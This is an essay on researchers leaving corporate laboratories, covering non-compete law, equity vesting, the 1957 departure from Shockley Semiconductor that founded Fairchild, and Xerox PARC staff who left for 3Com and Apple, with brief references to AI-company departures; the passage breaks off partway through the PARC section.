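# Researchers who leave corporate labs: Shockley, Xerox PARC, Bell Labs and the AI companies

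## What counts as a spin-out, and the claim to be tested

A spin-out is a new organisation whose founders left a laboratory or firm to start it. In 1957 eight researchers left Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in California and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Former staff of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (Xerox PARC) founded the networking company 3Com and the software company Adobe. Researchers also left Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, in the years after the court-ordered breakup of that monopoly (the divestiture) took effect on 1 January 1984. More recently, researchers have left AI companies, some to start businesses and some because they thought their employer was handling a dangerous technology badly.

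People often explain all of these cases by saying that the laboratory turned toward products, so the researchers who cared about the research left and continued it elsewhere. This causal claim can be wrong about a given laboratory in several ways.

### What a corporate research laboratory is for

A corporate research laboratory is a unit inside a company whose staff do research that is not tied to a product due soon. Most corporate research and development is development, which turns existing knowledge into a product or process. American businesses invested $337 billion in research and development in 2018, and only a fifth went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

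It is not obvious why a firm should pay for research. In 1885 T. D. Lockwood, head of American Bell Telephone's patent department, was sure that keeping a staff of professional inventors would never pay, and big firms then mostly bought their inventions from outside. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) trace what changed managers' minds in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*. General Electric approved its laboratory in 1900, after German chemists had invented rivals to its carbon-filament light bulb and its competitor Westinghouse had bought the rights to one of them. In the 1910s DuPont repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents because it lacked the scientific skill to understand them. Stricter antitrust enforcement later made it harder to grow by buying other firms, so managers invested more in in-house research.

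Universities could not always supply the science that companies needed. In the 1920s and 1930s, according to *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, firms were likely to fund science if they relied on fields in which American universities lagged. This was especially true of large firms in concentrated industries, which could keep more of the benefit. Bell Labs fits that description well. Its parent, AT&T, had a monopoly, and in the late 1960s the laboratory employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates.

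Some of the return on corporate research is indirect, such as the climate of discovery and contact with the cutting edge that MIT Technology Review mentions. But *Back to Basics*, which covers 4,736 firms between 1980 and 2006, found that firms that built their inventions on their own science invested more in it. A laboratory whose results the parent company does not use is presumably in a weak position when money is short, and it also has the most unused results for others to exploit.

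Research is also hard to manage. Projects run for years, with few milestones that a non-expert can judge, so Arora and colleagues argue that company research survives only where managers shield it from the short-term demands of the business divisions. But if they shield it too much, the laboratory's work drifts away from anything the company sells. Managers who worry about this have Xerox PARC in mind, among other examples. A turn toward products means moving a laboratory's money, staff or equipment from open-ended research to things the company can sell soon. American business as a whole has moved in that direction. Research fell from about 30 per cent of its research and development spending in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015.

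The AI cases need three more terms. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general AI models. Such companies fit the definition of a corporate laboratory imperfectly. Xerox made its money from copiers and kept its researchers in a separate building, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models their own researchers make, so their research is hard to separate from their business. A safety researcher is someone whose main work is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against human intent. Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. It is expensive and managers ration it, so moving compute from a safety team to a chatbot is a turn toward products even if salaries stay the same.

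### Four kinds of departure

An exodus is the departure of many researchers from one laboratory within a short time, wherever they go. Newspaper accounts of an exodus tend to group together people who did quite different things next.

Some researchers who leave start a spin-out. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004), a study of the disk drive industry, limits the term to ventures founded by ex-employees that compete in the parent's industry and have no equity tie to any established firm. That is too narrow for AI, where some leavers have founded non-profits that compete with nobody and others have taken investment from large technology firms. The broader definition requires only that the founders left to start the organisation, whether or not the old employer agreed.

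A corporate spin-off is a new company that the parent itself sets up, licenses or invests in. AT&T, for example, decided to place Bell Labs under a new company, Lucent, in 1996, so the move is not evidence of discontent among the researchers. If the parent grants a licence in order to launch the company, it is a spin-off. If the founders leave on their own account and buy a licence on terms open to anyone, it is still a spin-out. The literature does not keep to this usage. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), for instance, uses "spinoff" for firms that employees leave to found.

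Other researchers move to a rival, which creates no new organisation, though the old employer may lose just as much. Still others move to a university, where they can usually publish freely but have less equipment. Researchers have often moved from universities to companies, too. Wallace Carothers, the inventor of nylon, left Harvard for DuPont because it offered more time for research and better facilities. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI companies are now drawing professors and students out of universities. A few leavers instead join a government body or an existing charity, or stop working for a while.

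Researchers can also stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation in decline "exit" and objecting from within "voice". Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported on elite researchers leading a rebellion within their own companies, a form of voice that a count of departures does not include.

### What makes leaving possible

A researcher with a grievance and a good idea still needs money to start a company. Venture capitalists supply it by buying part of a young company long before it makes a profit, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. Such investors backed American start-ups from the 1950s, including laser firms with defence contracts, but Arora and colleagues date their prominence to the rise of the semiconductor and biotechnology industries. Investors who cannot judge a new technology look for other signs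 of quality, and Agarwal and colleagues point to the founder's last employer as one of them. A leading laboratory's reputation therefore makes it easier for its staff to raise money and leave.

The law also matters. A non-compete agreement is a contract term that bars a worker from joining or starting a competing firm for some time after leaving. The economist Kate Reinmuth told Smith in *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas* (2026) that roughly 30 to 45 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States are subject to one, and that they are especially common among engineers and scientists. Most states enforce these agreements if the period and area are reasonable, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in 2024 to ban most of them nationwide, but it never took effect.

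California has differed from other states since 1872, when its legislature voided almost all such agreements. Burnham Brown's *Analysis of Edwards v. Arthur Andersen, LLP* (2008) traces the rule to that year and notes that it has stood in section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code since 1941, with exceptions for people involved in the sale of a business. Some courts still let employers enforce narrowly drawn restraints until the state's Supreme Court ended this in the Edwards case in 2008, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008) describes. The current text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, voids employment non-competes outside the exceptions "no matter how narrowly tailored". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* adds that void agreements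 are unenforceable wherever the parties signed them.

So the basic rule was in force when the eight left Shockley, and it applied to PARC in Palo Alto. It applies today to OpenAI in San Francisco, whose staff can resign and go to Anthropic. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) calls Anthropic a direct competitor. The rule is Californian, and Bell Labs had its headquarters in New Jersey.

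People often credit California's law on non-competes for the gap between Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology district around Boston, but Reinmuth objects that California and Massachusetts differ in too many other respects. She and Emma Rockall instead studied 26 changes between 1991 and 2016 in how readily state courts enforced non-competes, and compared patenting in those states with patenting in states where the law did not change. An average-sized increase in enforceability cut patenting by about 14 per cent after five years, and by more among firms with venture capital. In Ohio, patenting fell and far fewer inventors moved between firms in the state after a 2004 ruling let employers impose non-competes on existing staff without offering anything in return.

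Defenders of non-competes reply that firms will not invest in training or secrets that departing employees can take with them. Starr (2026) reviews the evidence in *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses* and finds that recent studies mostly contradict this defence. They show that enforceable non-competes lower mobility, wages, innovation and the founding of firms, and that less restrictive terms often protect the employer well enough. Starr also finds that non-competes affect behaviour even where they are unenforceable, so a void clause may still stop someone from leaving. This work concerns how many of the researchers who want to leave can do so, not why they want to.

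Patents and trade secrets give an employer some protection but leave large gaps. A patent covers a particular invention but typically not research findings, which scientists often publish anyway. Much of what a researcher knows is also tacit, consisting of experience and judgement that nobody has written down. Agarwal and colleagues note that firms find it hard to detect when a former employee uses such knowledge. Antitrust policy has at times weakened patents further. After AT&T's 1956 settlement with the Department of Justice, liberal licensing helped smaller firms, including Fairchild, to improve on AT&T's technology.

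Trade secret law protects valuable information that a firm takes care to keep confidential, and it applies to departing employees even where non-competes are void. An employer must show that someone took or used an actual secret, since workers may take their general skills with them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are turning to such suits against competitors and former employees because other intellectual property protection for AI is limited. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026), an employment lawyer in Ontario, which also bans non-competes, warns that a suit involving OpenAI shows that hiring from a rival still carries risk.

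Leaving can also cost a researcher money. Technology companies pay partly in shares that vest, which means the employee comes to own them on a schedule. Suppose a company promises 4,800 shares that vest evenly each month over four years. A researcher who resigns after eighteen months keeps 1,800 and forfeits 3,000. If the company's value has multiplied in the meantime, the forfeited shares may be worth far more than a salary, which is why such arrangements are called "golden handcuffs".

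California's limits on contract terms that discourage workers from leaving probably do not apply to vesting. A state law bans most terms that require workers to pay their employer when they leave, if the contract was made on or after 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *A Deeper Dive Into California's New Limitations on "Stay or Pay" Clauses* (2026) argues that forfeiting unearned pay is different because the worker pays the employer nothing. The argument is about unpaid compensation in general, but it seems to cover ordinary vesting schedules.

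Wilson reported in *AI liquidity* (2026) that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion. Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, but once shares have vested and been sold, the money can support someone who resigns or fund a new organisation. Vesting also gives outsiders a rough way to judge why someone left. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, for example, is harder to attribute to money because Coxon gave up equity to leave, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026).

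### The common claim, in four premises

Spelled out, the common story about researchers who leave says this:

1. The laboratory's priorities changed.
2. They changed toward products.
3. The change caused the departures.
4. The leavers went on with the work that the laboratory had dropped.

The story depends on all of them. A laboratory may have aimed at products from the day it opened, in which case its priorities never changed and the researchers misread their employer. Or its priorities may have changed in another way, from one research programme to another, or away from a product that the staff wanted to build. *Spawned by opportunity or out of necessity?* (Bahoo-Torodi, 2024) reports that the prevailing view among scholars of employee-founded firms is that people leave because their employer will not commercialise their idea. In that case the researcher wants a product and the company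 does not, which is nearly the reverse of the common story.

Causation is the hardest part of the claim to establish. People who leave after a laboratory changes direction may be leaving over pay or a bad manager, or because the laboratory has shut. When Pfizer closed its research site in Ann Arbor in 2008, staff who had lost their jobs started 15 biotechnology companies within a year, which the closure can explain without any disillusionment. A turn toward products also doesn't always empty a laboratory. IBM redirected its research toward commercial uses in the mid-1990s, yet Arora and colleagues report that it had 1,200 researchers with doctorates in 1998, against 1,300 in 1979. Some of those may have replaced people who left in protest, which a headcount would not show. Famous cases are also a misleading sample, because historians are more likely to write about a spin-out that became Fairchild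 than about a laboratory that changed course without losing anyone.

Each case therefore raises four questions: whether and how the laboratory changed its research direction, what the leavers wanted, where they went, and what became of the laboratory and the new organisation. Budgets, staffing and equipment are better evidence of a change in direction than what either side said afterwards. For motives, letters and memos from the time are better evidence than interviews given decades later, when the founders have a company history to protect. Leavers with unvested shares or a pending lawsuit also have reasons to keep quiet. They may have gone to a spin-out, a corporate spin-off, a rival, a university or somewhere else. The laboratory may decline, or replace its people and carry on much as before. The new organisation may continue the old research for years, or drop it as soon as it has customers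 of its own.

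## 1955 to 1968: From Shockley Semiconductor to Fairchild and its successors

William Shockley, a physicist who had co-invented the transistor at Bell Labs, started his laboratory to make a product. Hoefler (1971), in the newspaper series that popularised the name "Silicon Valley", wrote that Shockley was the only one of the transistor's three inventors determined to exploit it commercially. He first asked Raytheon, an electronics company near Boston, to guarantee him $1 million over three years, and left after a month when its managers refused. In September 1955 he reached an agreement with Arnold Beckman, the founder of Beckman Instruments in southern California, who would pay for a new division under Shockley in Mountain View. One of the division's stated purposes was to develop automatic ways of producing diffused-base transistors. Its staff did research, but they were expected to have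 something to sell before long.

Shockley tried to hire his old colleagues from Bell Labs, but they would not leave New Jersey, so he recruited young scientists from elsewhere. One was Gordon Moore, a chemist doing basic research near Washington. In *Interview with Gordon E. Moore* (1996), he recalls working out what each published word of that research cost the taxpayer and deciding to do something more practical. Jay Last, a physicist finishing a doctorate at MIT, took psychological tests and received an offer of $675 a month. Shockley had 12 employees by the end of February 1956 and 23 by the spring, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Rise of Silicon Valley*. Hardly any of them knew semiconductors. Of the eight who later left together, only the physicist Robert Noyce had worked with semiconductors.

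### The transistor and the four-layer diode

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, but adding traces of other elements makes it conduct better. Some elements add spare electrons, making n-type silicon, and others leave gaps where electrons are missing, making p-type. Current passes easily in only one direction across the junction where the two types meet. A transistor has three layers, for example n-p-n, with a wire to each. A small current fed into the thin middle layer, the base, lets a much larger current flow between the outer two. This lets the transistor amplify a signal or work as a switch in almost any electronic equipment.

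Diffusion is a way of making a transistor's layers. Workers heat a slice of silicon in a furnace with a vapour of the chosen element, whose atoms soak into the surface to a depth that depends on time and temperature. In a diffused-base transistor, they make the base this way and can add the layer above it with a second diffusion. Manufacturers had previously made transistors one at a time, but with diffusion they could treat a whole slice and then cut it into many transistors. Researchers at Bell Labs had shown that a diffused-base transistor worked, but it was not yet a commercial device.

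The four-layer diode has the layers p-n-p-n and wires only at its two ends. It blocks current until the voltage across it passes a threshold, then switches on abruptly and stays on until the current nearly stops. Shockley had conceived it at Bell Labs for telephone exchanges, which need very large numbers of switches. One diode could replace three transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Valley's first silicon spin-out*. Noyce, in *Oral-History:Robert N. Noyce* (1975), called this kind of diode the equivalent of two transistors, "but unfortunately not as useful as two transistors".

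The staff thought they could sell the transistor sooner than the diode, mainly because it already had buyers. Noyce said the armed forces wanted silicon transistors, while the diodes had no existing market. Last (2007) explains in *Oral History of Jay Last* that the armed forces needed small, light components for airborne computers, and that germanium, the usual material, could not withstand the temperatures.

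The founders agreed less about which device was harder to make. To make consistent diodes, workers had to polish both faces of the slice exactly parallel and diffuse impurities in from both sides. Small errors changed the voltage at which the device switched on. According to Last (2004), in *Transcript of an Interview*, the people working on diffusion thought a transistor was hard enough without another layer. But Moore (2008), in *Oral History of Gordon Moore*, thought the processing was much the same for both, and that the diode was probably simpler to assemble because nobody had to attach wires to the inner layers. He objected to giving up a general-purpose device for one with "at best, very narrow applications".

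Shockley had some reason to choose the diode. Jay Last called it extremely intriguing and thought it would have been widely used if it had worked. He believed Shockley saw the transistor as Bell Labs' achievement and wanted to build a new reputation on the diode. That was a reasonable ambition for an inventor, but it did little for a small division with no product income.

### The break with Shockley in 1957

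By the start of 1957 the staff had other complaints. Shockley ran secret projects inside a single building. He said one of them might be as important as the invention of the transistor. Half of the forty or fifty staff worked on it, while the other half could not find out what it was. When some scientists said they would like to publish papers, Moore recalls, Shockley went home, worked out a theory overnight and told them to flesh it out and publish it. When a woman cut her hand on a metal point in a door, Shockley decided that somebody had put it there to hurt her and wanted the staff to take lie-detector tests. They refused, and Sheldon Roberts, a metallurgist, pointed out that the metal was only a broken pin.

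Last described in his notes a "semi-revolt" in January, when a group told Shockley they needed more control over their own work. One physicist left for Harvard in February. Last asked for a year's leave at Beckman's office in Munich, hoping Shockley would calm down in the meantime.

The open break came in May, when Beckman visited and asked for tighter control of spending. Shockley answered in front of the staff that he could take the group and find support somewhere else. Seven of the staff discussed this over lunch, and the engineer Victor Grinich said they should either do something or stop talking about it. Moore then telephoned Beckman and told him that Shockley would have to go almost by himself if he tried to move.

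About four dinners with Beckman followed. The seven asked him to bring in an experienced general manager, find Shockley a professorship and keep him on as a consultant. Shockley had won the Nobel Prize the previous autumn, so a university post would have been easy to arrange. Beckman seemed to agree, but at a final meeting he told them Shockley would stay in charge and they could accept that or leave.

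Accounts differ on why the appeal failed. Hoefler says that Beckman was willing to make the change but Shockley vetoed it. Moore had heard a rumour that someone at Bell Labs warned Beckman that the change would ruin Shockley's career. Last suspected Jack Morton, a senior Bell Labs manager, but added that he could be completely wrong.

In Hirschman's terms, the seven had tried voice before exit, but going over Shockley's head made it harder for them to stay. Moore says they felt that they had burned their bridges. They wanted an employer who would hire them all together and still had no plan to start a company. In June, Eugene Kleiner, an industrial engineer, and Rose Kleiner wrote to the New York brokerage Hayden Stone. *Makers of the Microchip* (Lecuyer and Brock, 2022) reproduces the letter. Two bankers from the firm, Bud Coyle and Arthur Rock, flew out and told the group to found their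 own company instead. Last could not imagine helping to run one. Moore found the idea easy to accept because they all had houses in the area and would not have to move.

Venture capital as it was later practiced barely existed, so the group and the bankers picked about 35 companies from the New York Stock Exchange that might want a semiconductor business, but all of them declined. Moore supposed that these companies could not offer outsiders a better deal than their own engineers had. Last remembered that lawyers stopped the more promising talks because they feared a trade-secrets lawsuit. By chance the bankers then met Sherman Fairchild, a wealthy inventor whose company, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, made aerial cameras in New York. Noyce, who was on better terms with Shockley than the others were, joined only when the plan was well advanced, after Roberts telephoned him in the middle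 of the night.

Fairchild Camera agreed to lend the new company $1.38 million over 18 months. In return, it got control of a majority of the votes through a trust and an option to buy all the shares for $3 million. The price would rise to $5 million if the company made profits for three years in a row, according to Abort Retry Fail's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. Each founder put in $500. These terms could make the founders fairly rich, but they would not control the company for long if it did well.

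The eight resigned on 18 September 1957 and signed the papers the next day. Beckman warned them that people would regard their actions as shameful. Hoefler attributes the name "traitorous eight" to Shockley, but it probably came later. Shockley's widow denied that he ever used it, and Last did not hear it for at least ten or fifteen years.

### Bad management or the wrong product?

The founders and their historians give two reasons for the departure: Shockley's management and the laboratory's move to the diode. The Computer History Museum's *1956* mentions both without ranking them, and Hoefler says much of the unrest centred on the diode. Moore (1998), in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology*, blames "internal problems that could not be resolved satisfactorily" and says only that the laboratory's focus "drifted" to the diode. When asked in 1995 why the eight had left, Moore began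 with Shockley's disruptive management and mentioned the diode only when he came to what the new company would make.

The seven seem to have objected more to Shockley's management than to the diode. The best evidence is that they asked Beckman for a different manager and were willing to keep Shockley as a consultant. If the diode had been their main grievance, one would expect them to have asked for the transistor programme back, though they may have counted on a new manager to restore it. But Last, one of the angriest, says he took no direct part in the arguments over the diode, and his notes from January 1957 concern how Shockley ran the lab.

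Most of the other evidence comes from interviews the founders gave between 1975 and 2008. By then the diode had failed and the transistor had made them famous, so they had good reason to remember the quarrel as a dispute over products in which they had been right. They still dwelt on Shockley's conduct, which makes the management explanation more credible. The two causes are also hard to separate, because Shockley changed the laboratory's main project without persuading the people who had to carry it out, and put much of the new work in a secret group.

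The eight probably wanted to leave because of bad management, but the dispute over the diode explains why they stayed together instead of scattering to different employers. According to Last, they always knew that they would make "the transistor that Shockley didn't want to make".

Shockley's laboratory moved away from the product it could have sold soonest, which is almost the opposite of the common story about researchers who leave. Shockley still meant to sell a product, but he chose his diode, which was more original and had no ready customers, over a plainer product that the armed forces would buy. The researchers who left were in a hurry to get to market. They fit the common story in one respect, because they carried on with work that their old laboratory had dropped.

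### Fairchild's first products and the end of Shockley's company

Fairchild Semiconductor began work on 1 October 1957 and soon leased an empty building about a mile from Shockley's laboratory. The founders had to make most of their own equipment, including a camera that used light to copy transistor patterns on to silicon. They built it from three matching home-movie camera lenses they found in a San Francisco shop. According to Last's notes, they were already discussing which products to make by 6 November (Moore and Last, 2006, *Transcript of an Interview*).

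Their first customer was IBM, which needed a silicon transistor that could switch the fairly large currents in a computer's memory. Fairchild shipped the first 100 in the summer of 1958, at $150 each. It sold more than $500,000 worth of transistors in 1958 and ended the year in profit.

These "mesa" transistors had a serious fault. The junction between two of the layers was exposed on the sides of a small flat-topped bump, where loose particles inside the metal can could short-circuit it. Tapping the can with a pencil could make almost any of them malfunction. Jean Hoerni, another of the founding physicists, had written down a solution on 1 December 1957, before the company had a product. Silicon forms a glassy layer of oxide when heated, and manufacturers usually stripped this layer off because they considered it dirty. Hoerni proposed leaving it on to cover and protect the junctions. His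 design needed four patterns, or masks, but the camera had only three lenses, so he could not build it yet. Last made the extra mask, and in March 1959 Hoerni had working "planar" transistors, which were more reliable than the mesa type and performed better.

Fairchild's workers were cutting slices of silicon into separate transistors, which customers wired back together into circuits. In January 1959 Noyce wrote down how the flat, insulated surface would let them leave the parts on one piece of silicon and join them with strips of aluminium laid over the oxide, with extra junctions to isolate them electrically. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had already built an integrated circuit, but he had joined its parts with loose wires, which Moore thought impractical for production. According to *Fairchild Semiconductor* (Laws, 2017), the company put its first integrated circuit, which had four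 transistors and five resistors, on sale in March 1961.

The eight founders had left to make a device that Bell Labs had already demonstrated. They finished that work within a year and then went well beyond it. Nobody had the integrated circuit in mind in September 1957, and the more important research came out of problems they met while manufacturing the original device.

Shockley kept working on the four-layer diode, and his company never made a profit. Beckman sold it in 1960 to Clevite, which sold it to the telecommunications group ITT. Hoefler reports that ITT could not find a buyer and closed it in mid-1968. Shockley became a professor at Stanford, much as the seven had proposed in 1957.

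### How Fairchild lost its own founders

In 1959 Fairchild Camera exercised its option to buy the company, which made the founders employees of a firm run from the other side of the country. People had already begun to leave. The eight had hired Ed Baldwin, an experienced general manager, because none of them had run a business. That March he left with about ten others to set up Rheem Semiconductor nearby.

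Non-competes were void in California, so Fairchild sued over trade secrets, claiming that its former employees had taken the manual describing its manufacturing process. One of them later told Hoefler that this was true, but that the court lost sympathy for Fairchild when it heard how the company's founders had treated Shockley. Rheem settled by paying $70,000 and promising not to use one process step.

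Four of the eight, Hoerni, Kleiner, Last and Roberts, left in 1961 and founded the semiconductor company Amelco, which became part of the electronics group Teledyne. Hoefler blames the New York managers, who were stingy with share options and spent California's profits on buying unsuccessful businesses. Last also wanted to build more elaborate circuits than he had at Fairchild.

Stock options became a lasting grievance at Fairchild. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth having only if the share price then rises. Fairchild's managers offered options to more of the staff only after the parent company's shares had become expensive. Murray Siegel, the first employee the eight hired, told Nuttall (*Silicon Valley's founding fathers*, 2007) that people did better by joining a start-up, where they could get options at a dollar or less.

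Noyce and Moore stayed at Fairchild longer than the other founders who went on to start another firm. Noyce suggested a new company to Moore in January 1968, but Moore refused, saying he had the best job in the industry. Noyce asked again in May, according to Chip History's *Intel's Birth*. By then Fairchild had lost money for the first time since its start-up phase, and Moore agreed. They incorporated the company that became Intel on 18 July. Each put in $245,000, and Rock raised another $2.5 million, according to a company history from Intel. Each man's investment was nearly five hundred times what he had put into Fairchild, and they now had no parent company.

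Moore blamed Fairchild's decline partly on control from the East Coast, but he admitted that he and his colleagues had made a great many mistakes. One may have been their handling of memory chips, on which Intel built its early business. Fairchild's researchers did pioneering work on them, but the company never turned it into a strong market position. Laws reports that when a Fairchild engineer first proposed a semiconductor memory, Moore dismissed it as economically ridiculous, though he had changed his mind by 1963.

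The last two founders did not start companies when they left. Grinich went to teach at Stanford and Berkeley in 1968, and the mechanical engineer Julius Blank became a consultant in 1969. Fairchild's sales kept growing through the 1970s, but the company never regained its former profitability. The oil-services company Schlumberger bought it in 1979 and sold it in 1987 to National Semiconductor, a rival that former Fairchild managers had rebuilt twenty years earlier.

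### Counting the descendants

So many of Fairchild's staff started companies that economists later used the name "Fairchild view" for the idea that working at a young firm teaches people to found one. Sources differ on how many companies came out of Fairchild. Hoefler traced 15 local semiconductor firms to Fairchild in 1968, and Nuttall counts 65 in total. Readers of a 1986 chart have counted 125 or 126. The Computer History Museum (2017) writes of "hundreds of ventures". It also repeats the research group Endeavor Insight's estimate that 92 public technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2014, together worth $2.1 trillion, could trace their origins to Fairchild.

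The counts differ partly because many of the firms did not exist in 1968. The 1986 chart also covers only semiconductor companies, while the 2014 estimate covers technology companies of any kind, but only those with publicly traded shares. Hoefler's map leaves out equipment makers such as Electroglas, which is a spin-out by the definition used here. Art Lasch, a technician at Fairchild, started it with his managers' encouragement.

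The largest difference comes from how each source defines descent. The strictest definition requires a founder to have come straight from Fairchild. A looser one includes companies whose founders came from Intel or another descendant, and then the descendants of those companies. The museum's family tree covers six generations and extends to social media. Someone who also counts investment as descent can add the hundreds of companies backed by the venture capital firms that Kleiner and Don Valentine, another Fairchild veteran, started in 1972. Laws places the founders of Google and Facebook in this line, though they never worked at Fairchild.

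## 1970 to 1998: From Xerox PARC to 3Com, Apple, Adobe and others

Xerox opened PARC in 1970 with a much vaguer purpose than Shockley's, and for about five years hardly anyone there had to think about sales. Yet most of the best-known people who left between 1979 and 1982 wanted to bring their inventions to market. They had concluded that Xerox would be too slow, or would try to sell them in the wrong way.

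### What Xerox wanted from PARC

Xerox had grown rich from one machine, the 914 copier. It cost about $2,000 to make when a typical office copier sold for $300, so in 1959 the company began leasing it for $95 a month, which covered 2,000 copies, and charging four cents for each additional copy. Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, report that the business then grew by 41 per cent a year for a dozen years.

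When Xerox's growth began to flatten at the end of the 1960s, its chief executive, Peter McColough, announced that the company would develop "the architecture of information". In 1969 he bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars. Jack Goldman, the head of research, told him that a company in the computer business should have a laboratory for it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), McColough's speechwriter later said that neither of them had a specific meaning in mind for "the architecture of information", and almost everyone who joined PARC in its early years had a different idea of its charter.

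PARC's managers did not assign projects. A researcher with an idea had to persuade colleagues to work on it. Robert Taylor recruited many of these colleagues. He had directed the American military's funding of computer research and knew the best people in the field.

In April 1973 the PARC researchers had a working Alto, a computer for one person at a time when most users shared a large machine. Its screen could show a page in several typefaces, and the user pointed at things with a mouse, which Doug Engelbart had invented at a nearby institute. Alan Kay's group wrote the Smalltalk programming language and the first overlapping windows for it. By the end of 1976 about 200 Altos were in daily use.

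Researchers connected the Altos with Ethernet, which joins the computers in a building by a single cable. A computer with something to send waits until the cable is quiet, then transmits a packet of data marked with the address of the receiving machine. If two computers transmit at once and the packets collide, each computer waits a random time and tries again. No central machine has to direct the traffic. Chuck Thacker, one of the Alto's designers, had the first idea for such a cable, and Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs spent a year working out how to make it work.

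The Altos shared a laser printer. A copier projects an image of the original onto a light-sensitive drum, which picks up toner and transfers it to paper. Gary Starkweather, an optical engineer at Xerox's older laboratory in Webster, New York, wanted to draw the image on the drum with a computer-controlled laser. His superior doubted that anyone in Webster would listen to Starkweather and suggested that Goldman take him to Palo Alto.

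### From the laboratory to the market

Xerox closed Scientific Data Systems in 1975, so by the time PARC had machines worth selling, the computer business it was founded to serve no longer existed. Until 1976 Xerox also had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products. Warren Teitelman, a programmer at PARC, admitted that the researchers had taken a detached view and assumed that somebody would take up their work.

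They then proposed that Xerox mass-produce an improved Alto, the Alto III. Xerox turned it down on 18 August 1976. Critics of Xerox usually have this decision in mind, but it was easier to defend then than it looks now. In the Computer History Museum's *Desktop Publishing Pioneer Meeting* (2017), a recorded discussion among veterans of the field, the Alto designer Butler Lampson recalled that PARC's staff used to say they were building time machines. They built computers that would make commercial sense in ten years so that they could learn in the meantime how to write the software. By that reckoning, a computer like the 1973 Alto would make commercial sense in about 1983, a year before Apple released the Macintosh.

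Managers had less excuse for being slow with the laser printer. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked for bids to supply five of them. Goldman could not persuade the executive in charge to bid, because Xerox might have lost $150,000 if the printers broke down as often as copiers did. Two years later a committee was about to choose a rival technology for the company's computer printers. Goldman commandeered a plane on a Monday night, flew two vice presidents to California to see the laser printer working, and had them back for a meeting on Wednesday morning. The committee chose the laser, but Xerox insisted on building it into a new series of copiers and did not sell a laser printer until 1977.

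That year PARC's staff demonstrated their whole system to Xerox's managers at a conference in Boca Raton, Florida. Charles Geschke, who was there, left thinking that the researchers understood their work but had great difficulty explaining it to the managers.

Xerox brought out an office computer, the Star, in 1981. It cost $16,995, and a system for three users with a network and a printer came to more than $100,000. Customers had to buy the whole system from Xerox's sales force and could not add another company's equipment or software. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that managers were repeating what had worked for copiers.

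After 1976, the scientists at PARC themselves concentrated on turning their existing inventions into products, contrary to the common story, and started little that was entirely new. Kay came to regret this. He thought they should have thrown the Altos away after three years and moved on to machines ten times faster, but there was no capital for that.

### Metcalfe, Tesler, Simonyi and the other leavers

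Metcalfe left in January 1979, impatient with Xerox's indecision about its inventions, and founded 3Com that June. He expected to sell networks for desktop computers, which were then mainly hobbyists' machines. He worked as a consultant for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a maker of mid-sized computers, and then persuaded Xerox to license its four Ethernet patents to him for a single payment of $1,000.

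Xerox had a reason for licensing Ethernet to Metcalfe so cheaply. It wanted to connect its printers and workstations to the DEC computers it used in large numbers, and it needed DEC's help. Xerox, DEC and Intel agreed to publish Ethernet as an open standard that any manufacturer could use. Metcalfe's licence was not exclusive, and he had already resigned when he asked for it, so 3Com is a spin-out even though Xerox co-operated.

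3Com raised its first million dollars or so in February 1981, six months before IBM released its personal computer. It later did best with cards that plugged into IBM's machines and let them share files and printers. Metcalfe had planned to employ his own sales force, as Xerox did. But he and his wife had been publishing a directory of network suppliers, which sold hundreds of copies at $125 each, and he realised from this work that independent dealers could sell the cards for him.

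Larry Tesler left PARC for Apple in 1980. At PARC he had worked on removing "modes" from software. A mode is a state in which the same key does something different from usual. In PARC's main text editor, Bravo, if a user typed the word "edit" in command mode, the E selected the whole document, the D deleted it, the I started inserting text, and the T became the document's only letter. Tesler's alternative, Gypsy, had no separate command mode, and people edited by cutting, copying and pasting.

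Tesler spent his last year at PARC flying around the country with the Notetaker, a battery-powered computer that fitted under an aircraft seat. Xerox executives talked of buying 20,000 if he would speak to one more colleague in another state, but the necessary meeting never took place. He had also met engineers from Apple, who impressed him. When he told Taylor that PARC did not have all the clever people, Taylor told him to hire the others. Tesler replied that there were hundreds of them, and he says he decided at that moment to leave.

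Xerox had already let Apple see PARC's work. It had invested $1 million in Apple, and its executives pressed PARC's managers to give Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, a detailed demonstration. The demonstration encouraged him to build a computer with the same kind of screen. Apple got the general idea from that visit and much of the practical knowledge by hiring people from PARC. John Warnock, another PARC researcher, recalls that Jobs hired away a whole group of his colleagues.

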